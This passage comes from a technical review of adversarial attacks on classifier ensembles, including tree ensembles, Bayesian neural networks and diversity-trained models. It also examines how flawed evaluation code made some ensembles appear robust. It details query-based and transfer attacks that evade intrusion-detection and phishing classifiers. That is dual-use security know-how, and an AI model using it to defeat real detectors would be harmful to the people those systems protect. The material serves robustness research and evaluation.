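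Next, the attacker estimates which direction leads further into the wrong class. From the boundary point $x_t$, the attack takes $B$ short steps of length $\delta$ in random directions $u_b$ and averages the directions according to the labels:

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead to errors count positively and the others negatively, so $v$ points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack moves along $v$, halving the step until the new point is misclassified, and then bisects towards the original again. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with each round.

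In the three-tree example, the attacker might start with all features at 1, where every tree is wrong. The attacker then bisects towards zero, trying 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the ensemble is wrong each time. After these four queries the input is within the budget, and the attacker has not had to find a direction.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median largest pixel change was 0.023 (about 6/255) after 1,000 queries and 0.008 after 5,000. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 1,000 queries would have taken just over half a minute.

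The convergence proof for HopSkipJump also assumes smooth scores, but the method suits trees better than that suggests. A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces, each at a threshold of one feature. Near such a face, the probes that cross it change the label, and the average points straight across. The probes cannot detect a threshold further away that would open a shorter route. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found in *BOSH* that label-only attacks that improve one starting point step by step often get stuck at a needlessly large perturbation. They instead run the attack from many starts, drop the poor ones early and use the results to choose new ones. This needed about a tenth of the queries that repeating the attack from random starts would take.

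| Attack | What the attacker needs | Trees that return scores | Votes that return only a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | Gradient | No signal | No signal |
| ZOO | Scores | Usually no signal | No signal |
| Square Attack | Scores | Works | Blind until the label changes |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Works | Works |
| Transfer | A surrogate | Works if the perturbation carries over | Works if the perturbation carries over |

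HopSkipJump also relies on getting the same label for the same input every time, which an ensemble with random answers does not guarantee.

### The first attacks on trees

Researchers knew early that decision trees were vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) computed adversarial examples on a logistic regression, a linear model whose gradient is easy to compute, and gave them to other kinds of classifier. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them and a support vector machine 91.43%. Adversarial examples also transferred to ensembles that combined different kinds of model.

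Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, attacked boosted trees directly, using labels alone. They replaced the flat score with a quantity that does vary, the distance from the input $x_0$ to the nearest error in a given direction θ:

$$g(\theta) = \min\big\{\lambda > 0 : f(x_0 + \lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|) \neq y\big\}.$$

Here $f$ is the predicted label. The attacker measures $g$ by bisection, then uses finite differences to find directions that make it smaller. ZOO also uses finite differences, but it applies them to the score, which does not change when the input to a tree ensemble moves slightly. This attack works on trees because turning the direction slightly changes the distance to a face of the boundary. The distance $g$ can still jump where one face ends and another begins.

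The test used LightGBM models on MNIST and on HIGGS, a set of simulated particle collisions. On MNIST, where the model had 98.09% accuracy, the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation fell from 0.61 after about 5,000 queries to 0.55 after 32,000. On HIGGS, it fell from 0.35 after 4,200 queries to 0.17 after 30,000. The same attack needed an average perturbation of 1.01 on an undefended convolutional network for MNIST, even with 126,000 queries, so perturbations about half as large were enough to fool the boosted trees.

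An attacker who has the trees can do even better without a gradient. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses the fact that the prediction depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. The attack searches for the nearest valid combination of leaves that gives a wrong answer. On ensembles of up to hundreds of trees, it found smaller perturbations than label-only attacks and ran up to thousands of times faster than an earlier method based on integer programming. Full knowledge of the trees therefore helps an attacker, provided that the attack uses the split thresholds.

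*CARE* shows that the choice of attack matters a lot on CICIDS2017, a network traffic dataset. HopSkipJump succeeded on 97.67% of inputs against XGBoost, 99.74% against an ensemble of tree models and 96.64% against an ensemble mixing trees with neural networks. ZOO succeeded on 21.96%, 50.85% and 49.75% against the same three models. But the two attacks had different limits on how much they could change an input. ZOO could change each feature by up to 0.05, while HopSkipJump could change the features by a total of 1, even if all of that change fell on a single feature.

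Comparing models under HopSkipJump alone avoids that problem. Its success rate was between 68% and 79% on the four single neural networks and 65.61% on an ensemble of them, so the models that gradient attacks could not fool were easier to fool with HopSkipJump.

ZOO did fool a single decision tree 99.74% of the time. Traffic features often bunch together after scaling, so some thresholds may lie close enough for ZOO's tiny steps to cross. Another attack, NES, estimates a gradient from random changes to many features at once, and it fooled XGBoost 79.84% of the time. This suggests that gradient estimation can work on a model whose output changes in jumps, if the attack's steps are wide enough.

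### Phishing and intrusion classifiers in 2026

The July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarev shows most clearly how ZOO can make a tree ensemble look more robust than it is. Its models are two tree ensembles (a random forest and XGBoost) and a small neural network.

The four datasets cover phishing web addresses, two kinds of network traffic record and encrypted traffic. Rajhans and Khawarev scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.30 per feature. They summarised each result as an average of the accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.30:

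$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{0.30}\int_0^{0.30} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

This robustness index gives much weight to small budgets, so accuracy at the full budget is lower than the index suggests.

| Data and model | Accuracy, unaltered | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
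| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On phishing, Square Attack lowers XGBoost's index to 0.362 with 150 queries per input. ZOO used 980 queries per input at each budget but left XGBoost almost as accurate as with no attack. Anyone comparing that result with the neural network's 0.610 under FGSM would choose XGBoost. Over five random seeds, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

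Rajhans and Khawarev also checked whether ZOO had simply run out of queries. On phishing, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200, and at 0.970 in a second test that varied how many features ZOO examined. The random forest's index fell slightly in both tests. They attribute this difference to the forest's averaging, which smooths its boundary. The size of the trees may matter too, because more thresholds can bring a model's output closer to a smooth slope, which is easier for ZOO to estimate. The forest's trees were up to 12 comparisons deep and could hold up to 4,095 thresholds each, while XGBoost's were up to 6 deep and could hold up to 63.

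HopSkipJump is much weaker than Square Attack in some rows, but this is weak evidence against the method, since it had only eight rounds of 20 probes each. If the boundary were flat, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be about $\sqrt{2B/(2B+\pi d)}$ for $B$ probes and $d$ features. For 20 probes, that is 0.75 with the 10 features of NF-ToN-IoT and 0.36 with the 83 of HIKARI-2021. Consistent with this, HopSkipJump on XGBoost comes close to Square Attack on NF-ToN-IoT and falls far behind on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarev also ran it on 120 inputs instead of 300, so small differences mean little.

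The results for the neural network also contain a warning sign, because one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD. This is probably because PGD took ten steps of 0.01 and so could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.05, PGD became the stronger attack on UNSW-NB15, with an index of 0.679 against 0.713 for FGSM.

As a defence, Rajhans and Khawarev enlarged the training data by a quarter with inputs perturbed by Square Attack. XGBoost's index on phishing rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack, while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by only 0.001. Under ZOO the index fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so a test with ZOO alone would have shown only a loss. The gain was smaller elsewhere, and the forest on phishing got slightly worse. The retrained models faced only the attacks from the original test, so it is unknown how they would fare against a search over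 leaves.

### Voting ensembles against transferred examples

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (September 2026) tested whether combining different kinds of model is safer than relying on trees alone. The systems tested classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi used eight attacks to perturb malicious records against a surrogate neural network, then gave the perturbed records to fifteen models and three ensembles. Two of the attacks, ZOO and HopSkipJump, work by querying a model, but they queried the surrogate, so the study measures transfer and does not show how well the ensembles would withstand query attacks.

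The ensembles combined models chosen from a pool of seven tree-based models and two neural networks for their accuracy on unaltered records. One took a majority vote, another averaged probabilities, and the third used another classifier trained on the members' outputs. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on normal and malicious records, averaged 0.87 on the test with transferred examples, compared with 0.91 for LightGBM alone and 0.89 for a single neural network.

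The balanced accuracy of 0.87 overstates robustness to the attacks, because the test set also contained unaltered records. Only 47% of the malicious records were perturbed, and balanced accuracy gives half its weight to normal traffic, which the attacks did not alter. The majority vote classified 60% of the perturbed records as normal, compared with 55% for averaging and 52% for the trained combination. A classifier that misses 60% of the perturbed records, catches 97% of the other malicious ones and makes almost no errors on normal traffic would still have a balanced accuracy of about 0.85.

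The success rates against the single models partly explain why voting did not help. They can be estimated from the detection rates that Alatawi reports with and without the perturbed records. LightGBM missed about 25% of the perturbed records, but six of the nine models in the pool each missed more than half, including the random forest, which missed about 70%. A majority vote cannot be expected to correct errors that most of its members make. Choosing members by their accuracy on unaltered records did not prevent such errors.

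Alatawi's abstract gives the average success rate against all fifteen single models as 0.41, but the body of the paper gives 0.56, which fits the detection rates. The pool of members also included the surrogate. If the surrogate had a vote, the attacker had full knowledge of one member, which makes the test somewhat harder for the ensembles than pure transfer.

Alatawi's defence, a LightGBM ensemble trained on perturbed records as a third class, lowered the success rate to 3%. But the training and test perturbations came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate. A separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a record, so the attacks leave recognisable traces. The success rate may therefore be low because the ensemble recognises those traces, which a different attack might not leave.

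### Whether the perturbed inputs could exist

Altering a row of features may produce one that describes no possible web page or connection, whereas an image with slightly altered pixels is still an image. Rajhans and Khawarev changed every feature independently. In traffic records, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so some of their perturbed records could not come from real traffic.

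They consider the phishing features more realistic, since whoever builds the page controls most of them. But they describe these features as having two or three possible values. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the full budget changes a 0 to at most 0.15, a value no page can have. In UNSW-NB15, the network protocol is a numeric code, and a perturbation can change it to a value between the codes of two protocols.

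Alatawi likewise perturbed rescaled features rather than packets. Requiring valid inputs would leave the attacker fewer options, so attacks should succeed less often at the same budget. However, real attackers have no reason to respect a limit of 0.30 standard deviations and can often pad their traffic far beyond it.

*CARE* includes functions meant to keep the inputs valid. For network traffic, these functions let the attacker change only the features that can vary freely. They then recompute the features that depend on those and keep the rest fixed. For malware, they restrict changes to the end of a file and to unused gaps inside it. Zhang, Liu and Dong also attacked complete programs, and their strongest attack lowered MalConv's detection rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. MalConv is a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes, so the result does not apply to trees.

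## Bayesian ensembles and the proof that their gradients vanish

Unlike decision trees, the members of a Bayesian neural network each have a gradient an attacker could follow, because they are ordinary neural networks. A 2020 theorem addresses attacks that use the average of those gradients.

### An ensemble drawn from a posterior

Ordinary training produces one set of weights $w$. Bayesian training instead gives a probability to every possible set. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, often a bell curve around zero for each weight, and multiplies it by the likelihood $p(D|w)$, the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the correct labels in the training data $D$:

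$$p(w|D) \propto p(D|w)\,p(w).$$

The result is the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. To classify an input, the user draws $n$ sets of weights from the posterior and averages the outputs of the $n$ networks:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w|D).$$

When it makes predictions, a Bayesian neural network is an ensemble that averages its members' outputs. The members largely agree on inputs like the training data and may disagree on other inputs.

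Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic neural network, so researchers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of weights like a simulated particle and, if it runs long enough, returns samples from the true posterior. It is the most accurate method but requires the most computation. Variational inference requires less because it fits a simple distribution to the posterior, such as an independent normal distribution for each weight.

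### Why the average gradient is zero

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, considered an FGSM attack that averages the gradients of the members' losses:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\langle \nabla_x L(x, w)\rangle\big),$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over the posterior. According to their theorem, this average is zero at almost every point where data occur, provided that the networks are extremely wide, the data unlimited and the training complete. FGSM then returns the input unchanged.

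The argument starts with the data manifold, the thin surface that real digits occupy in the space of all possible 784-pixel MNIST images, most of which look like static. A fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss has no slope along it. Any remaining slope must be perpendicular to the surface, pointing to where the network had no training data. If real data filled every direction around an image, the loss would be zero throughout the neighbourhood, which would then contain no adversarial examples.

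The components of the members' gradients that point off the surface must then cancel in the average. For every network that fits the data and has gradient $g$ at a point on the surface, Carbone and colleagues construct another that fits the data equally well and has gradient $-g$ at that point. If the prior favours neither network, both have the same posterior probability.

This argument is incomplete because even if each network has an opposite partner, the networks leaning one way could have more total probability than those leaning the other way. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture. It proves the cancellation when the data manifold is a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin.

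Their proof uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a covariance function $K(x, x')$ that gives how closely the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ vary together. As a network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights gets wider, its output approaches such a process. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average prediction has the form

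$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,K(x, x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$.

Suppose we move a point $x$ on the surface a distance $t$ in a direction $v$ perpendicular to the surface. For wide fully connected networks, $K(x, x_i)$ depends only on the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$ and their dot product. All the training inputs lie on the surface, so $v \cdot x_i = 0$ and the dot product stays the same. The squared length of $x$ grows from $\|x\|^2$ to $\|x\|^2 + t^2$. The average prediction therefore depends on $t$ only through $t^2$, and its slope at $t = 0$ is zero.

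Informally, the training data contain no information that distinguishes the two sides of the surface, and the prior treats both sides alike. The ensemble's average prediction is therefore the same at $x + tv$ and $x - tv$. Because this average is a smooth function, its slope along $v$ is zero at $x$.

The earlier two-member ensemble with cancelling gradients has this structure. Member B is the mirror image of member A, and their average has zero slope at $x_2 = 0$ but is still wrong at $x_2 = 0.1$.

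### What the proof assumes and where it stops

The result rests on several conditions that real networks meet only roughly:

- **Infinite width.** The image experiments used layers of about 512 to 1,024 neurons.
- **The exact posterior.** HMC approaches it, while cheaper methods may be far from it.
- **Zero loss on the whole data manifold.** Without it, a slope along the surface remains.
- **A flat manifold, in the later proof.** On a linear subspace, the sum of any two valid images is also a valid image, but adding a 3 to a 7 gives no digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because nearby training points have the most influence on a prediction. They do not prove this.

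Even if every condition holds, the theorem covers only the gradient at points on the surface and does not limit how much the prediction changes under a perturbation of size ε. For some covariance functions, the result is easy to extend to finite perturbations. With $K = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, a common choice for Gaussian processes, moving off the surface by $t$ multiplies every term of $m$ by the same factor, $\exp(-t^2/2\ell^2)$. The average shrinks but keeps its sign, so a two-class prediction based on the sign never changes. The covariance functions of wide neural networks generally have no such common factor, so the terms of $m$ can shrink or grow at different rates and the sign may flip.

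PGD with a random start begins off the surface, where the theorem does not apply. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the slope of a Gaussian process on a simple problem and found that it was zero on the surface but not away from it.

Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the perpendicular gradient generally varies between members, so the protection exists only on average. In practice an attacker averages a finite number of members, which leaves a small random gradient. Both theorem papers acknowledge that FGSM could still succeed with a tiny average gradient if the gradient's sign pointed in a useful direction.

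The result also does not extend to every ensemble. Carbone and colleagues expect no protection from bootstrap ensembles, which train each member on a different random sample of the data. They reason that resampling makes the members differ along the surface, while the gradients cancel only if the members differ off it.

Bortolussi and colleagues write that their result "only guarantees protection against gradient-based adversarial attacks" and that it is unclear whether the guarantee extends to other attacks.

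The theorem did hold up in a test that closely met its conditions. Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks on data along a straight line in the plane and measured the slope at right angles to the line. The slope averaged 0.013 to 0.048 for HMC ensembles of networks with 512 neurons, depending on the noise assumed in the training data, and 0.123 for a single ordinary network of that size. With 16 neurons, it averaged 0.056 to 0.113 for the ensembles and 0.434 for the ordinary network.

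### Random signs did more damage than PGD

Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They attacked 500 images per ensemble with a budget of ε = 0.1, averaging the gradients of 250 members. For comparison, they changed every pixel by +ε or −ε at random. The table's accuracies on unaltered images are approximate.

| Ensemble (accuracy) | Unaltered | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
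|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 95% | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 89% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 92% | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients vanish. It is also a warning sign of gradient masking, since random perturbations within the budget caused errors that the gradient attacks missed.

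The theorem does not explain the size of the gap. If the true average gradient were zero, the average over 250 members would be small random noise, and the signs of that noise would make FGSM behave roughly like the random attack. The HMC ensemble on MNIST should then have kept about 85% accuracy under FGSM. It kept 96.0%, or 55 more correct images out of 500, which is far too large a difference to be chance. An attack that left most images unchanged would produce a figure like that, because accuracy would match that on the original images. This suggests that the computed gradients were exactly zero for many images, which an average of 250 varying gradients would almost never be.

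Carbone and colleagues also compared more than 1,000 networks and found that the more accurate HMC ensembles were also more robust, the reverse of the usual trade-off. But they measured robustness by how much FGSM changed the predictions, so a fault in the attack would affect this result too.

The later paper reports lower figures. Its ensembles average 50 members, each with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and the budget is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST.

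| Network (accuracy) | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |

PGD is now stronger than FGSM in every row, as expected, and accuracy under attack is higher the closer the approximation is to the true posterior. These results look much more plausible than those of 2020. However, the table no longer includes the comparison with random signs, so it cannot show whether the gradient attacks on the HMC ensembles did better than chance.

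### Errors in the attack code

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the public code behind the two papers and found three problems with the attacks.

The networks produced very large logits. If the correct class's logit is 110 higher than every other, softmax gives each of the other classes a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of the correct class becomes exactly 1, the gradient becomes exactly 0, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of the samples, which fits the pattern in the 2020 table.

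Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) had already encountered this problem in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, on networks modelled on those of Carbone and colleagues. The networks were so confident that the researchers could not compute gradients from the probabilities. They computed the loss from the logits instead, and the attack worked again.

The code also applied softmax twice. The ensemble outputs probabilities, but standard attack software is designed to take logits and applies softmax itself. With ten classes, a prediction of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest becomes 0.23 for that class and 0.085 for each of the others. The loss can then range only from 1.46 to 2.46, which weakens the attack.

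The last problem is that the attack averaged the members' gradients, as in the theorem. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions first and then taking the gradient of the loss:

$$\text{averaged gradients:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla_x L\big(f(x,w_i), y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{averaged prediction:}\quad \nabla_x L\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x,w_i),\, y\Big).$$

The two expressions differ because the loss is not linear. Take two classes, and let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives the correct one and $z_i$ its lead in logits. With cross-entropy, the gradients become

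$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla_x z_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x z_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Suppose three members assign the correct class probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.57, so the ensemble is still right, and the attacker needs to work on the two members that are not yet fooled. The member that is already fooled gets 77% of the total weight in the averaged gradients, but only about 4% in the gradient for the averaged prediction. Averaging the gradients therefore directs most of the effort at a member whose probability can hardly fall any further.

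This difference affects how well an attack works on a finite ensemble, but not whether the theorem holds. On an exactly flat surface, the mirror argument applies to averaged predictions as well as averaged gradients.

### The re-evaluation and its budget

Feng and colleagues repaired the attack by dividing the logits by 100 while computing the perturbations, then tested those perturbations on the original networks. The HMC ensemble's accuracy on MNIST fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.19% under PGD, and from a reported 96.0% to 11.62% under FGSM. The variational ensemble's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07% under PGD.

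The two sets of figures use different perturbation budgets. Feng and colleagues' appendix gives ε = 0.3 and 40 steps for the new PGD attack, compared with 0.1 and 15 steps in 2020. The budget matters a great deal on MNIST. The ordinary network in Bortolussi and colleagues' table kept 33.4% accuracy under PGD at 0.1, while an ordinary convolutional network in Feng and colleagues' tests kept 1.10% at 0.3. The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% therefore combines the corrected attack with a much larger perturbation, and doesn't measure the effect of the coding errors alone.

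Fashion-MNIST allows a fairer comparison because both groups used ε = 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy for an HMC ensemble under PGD, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.73% for one of their own. The networks differ, so the corrected attack may not account for the whole gap. Feng and colleagues also found errors of the same kind in the code of a related 2021 paper on Bayesian networks. On Fashion-MNIST at the same ε, an HMC ensemble had 40% accuracy under the faulty attack and about 6% under a correct attack.

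Comparing Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same corrected attack avoids the problem of mismatched budgets. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Bayesian averaging gave no clear advantage.

| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Convolutional, HMC | 0.57% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Convolutional, ordinary | 1.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional, HMC | 6.73% |
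| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional, ordinary | 8.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18, variational | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18, ordinary | 4.74% |

Almost every undefended network fails at budgets this large, so small differences in robustness would not show. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets for this reason. Accuracy at these budgets varied widely with the random seed and the training settings, but they saw no marked advantage for the Bayesian networks.

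They do not dispute the theorem, but they object that a result about an infinite limit does not seem to explain what happens in finite networks. Their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, against about 1.8 million for one of Carbone and colleagues' networks, and they leave open how larger HMC ensembles would perform. This is a real limitation because the theorem predicts more cancellation in wider networks. Still, anyone who claims that wide HMC ensembles resist PGD at a given budget now needs to show it with a correct attack.

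In the journal version of the proof, accepted in March 2024, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) still claimed that their experiments show robustness to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Their evidence for robustness to gradient-free attacks comes from the ZOO attack.

### How independent ZOO is of the gradient

Bortolussi and colleagues chose ZOO because other researchers had found that attacks using numerical estimates of the gradient can work on networks that hide their gradients. They ran it on their most accurate networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It was much less effective against the Bayesian ensembles than against ordinary networks, and HMC ensembles resisted it better than variational ones.

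But ZOO queries a model only to estimate its gradient. This gets around a defence that merely prevents the attacker from computing the gradient, such as a step with no usable derivative. It doesn't help if the true gradient is zero. The mirror argument makes the problem worse, because ZOO compares the loss at equal distances on either side of the input. In a direction $v$ perpendicular to a flat data surface, the ideal ensemble makes the same prediction on both sides, so

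$$\frac{J(x + hv) - J(x - hv)}{2h} = 0$$

for every step size $h$, however large. Both points could be misclassified and the estimate would still be zero. Very large logits can defeat ZOO as well, if both queries return a probability that rounds to exactly 1.

The theorem predicts that ZOO will fail. That failure therefore supports the theorem, but it is weak evidence that no adversarial examples lie near the image. An independent test would compare the loss at points far from the image and keep the best, as Square Attack does, without estimating a gradient.

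Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, had run such a test two years before the ZOO experiment. Wicker and Laurenti are also authors of both theorem papers. Their genetic algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random perturbations within the budget and query the ensemble on each perturbed image.
2. Pick random pairs and keep whichever perturbation in each pair gives the higher loss.
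3. Combine the winners into new perturbations and change some of them at random.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the best perturbation.

The experiments used networks with one hidden layer on MNIST at ε = 0.1. HMC ensembles kept about 95% accuracy under PGD, close to their accuracy on unaltered images. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that gradient attacks had left correctly classified, which would lower accuracy to around 57% in the worst case. ZOO, like PGD, did hardly any damage. On Fashion-MNIST, at ε = 0.05, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC ensembles.

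The advantage depended on how closely the ensemble approximated the posterior. PGD reduced ensembles trained with SWAG, a method that needs little compute and is close to ordinary training, to about 10% on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD was the strongest attack for every method except HMC. This pattern fits the theorem well, since the gradient was least useful where the approximation was best. But some of the pattern may come from weak PGD, which took only five steps and may have had the numerical problems Feng and colleagues later found.

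Yuan and colleagues note that the HMC ensembles were still considerably more robust than ordinary networks are usually reported to be. That may be true at ε = 0.1, but accuracy after a genetic search is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Feng and colleagues used no query attacks because the corrected PGD already broke every ensemble they tested.

### Perturbations from a surrogate

Yuan and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They trained an ordinary network as a surrogate by replacing the label of each training image with the ensemble's averaged prediction, then ran PGD on the surrogate. Against HMC ensembles on MNIST, this did considerably better than PGD on the ensemble itself, though not as well as the genetic algorithm. An attacker with less knowledge again caused more errors, which is another sign of masking. Yuan and colleagues explain the result by saying that the surrogate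 has a meaningful gradient and that the attack computes the perturbation without using the ensemble.

An attacker who has the posterior can build a surrogate without any training. Däubener and colleagues set every weight to its posterior mean, which turns the ensemble into one ordinary network, and attacked that network with FGSM. The perturbations transferred to variational ensembles about as well as those from FGSM with gradients averaged over five members on MNIST, or seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, attacking a batch took 88 milliseconds instead of 366. Running PGD on the averaged network worked less well, because the perturbations fitted that one network too closely.

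Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported much stronger resistance in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. They tested networks on German traffic signs and on satellite pictures with or without an aeroplane. With ε = 0.10, PGD reduced an ordinary convolutional network to 2.43% accuracy on the traffic signs, while variational Bayesian networks kept between 73% and 79%.

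But Pang and colleagues computed all their perturbations on the ordinary network, even for the attacks they list as white-box or query attacks. The ordinary network was therefore tested on perturbations designed for it, while the Bayesian networks were tested on transferred ones. A second ordinary network, trained separately, would probably also have scored well above 2.43%, and without that control the results don't show that Bayesian averaging helped. The Square Attack results (between 68% and 86% for the Bayesian networks) also measure how well perturbations transfer, since the attack never queried those networks.

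On the satellite pictures, the same experiment is evidence against the robustness of the Bayesian networks. PGD examples transferred from a single ordinary network left them with between 21% and 28% accuracy on a task with only two classes. The attack used no queries and no method designed to improve transfer.

Feng and colleagues leave transfer attacks by someone without access to the posterior for further research. They also recommend using transfer to check white-box results. If an ensemble seems robust, they suggest attacking a fixed network with weights drawn from the ensemble's posterior and testing whether the perturbations also fool the ensemble.

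### Using disagreement to detect attacks

A Bayesian ensemble might also protect its users by detecting an attack. If the members' predictions for an input differ or have low confidence, the system can withhold its answer. Researchers studying this idea often use dropout, which switches off random units in a network for each prediction, and treat the results as samples from a posterior.

In a 2018 study, Smith and Gal reported that such uncertainty could help detect adversarial examples on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found errors in that study's code as well, including a second softmax and a bug that erased most of the content of the noisy comparison images. After they corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance.

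Their strongest attack on this system began with a transfer. Gradients shrank when they ran PGD on the dropout ensemble, so they first switched dropout off and attacked the resulting fixed network. Starting from the perturbed image, they then took 40 steps to reduce the ensemble's uncertainty. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, the attack lowered accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

HMC ensembles did somewhat better at detection. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked MNIST images, rejected those with the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Rejecting at random would give about 50% if every attacked image were misclassified. Under an attack on both accuracy and uncertainty, the HMC ensemble scored 60.16%, while three cheaper approximations scored between 17.5% and 27.3%. On Fashion-MNIST,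 however, the HMC ensemble scored 41.30%, which means it tended to reject unaltered images before attacked ones.

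## Ensembles trained for diversity under transfer attacks

The members of a Bayesian ensemble differ because they are separate draws from one posterior. Other ensemble defences make their members differ by adding a training-loss term that penalises them for failing in the same way. The main aim is to stop transfer attacks, because a perturbation computed on a surrogate should then fool perhaps one member, and the others should correct the error. Several of these ensembles resist transfer well, but PGD still breaks most of them.

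### Why perturbations transfer

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on an explanation of adversarial examples that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Images contain robust features, which people recognise and which survive small perturbations, and non-robust features, which are patterns that correlate with the label but mean nothing to a person. A small perturbation can erase or reverse a non-robust feature. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both help a network predict labels. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features for one network often reverses it for another.

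One measure of how much two models share is the cosine between their input gradients. For models $F$ and $G$ with losses $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$,

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

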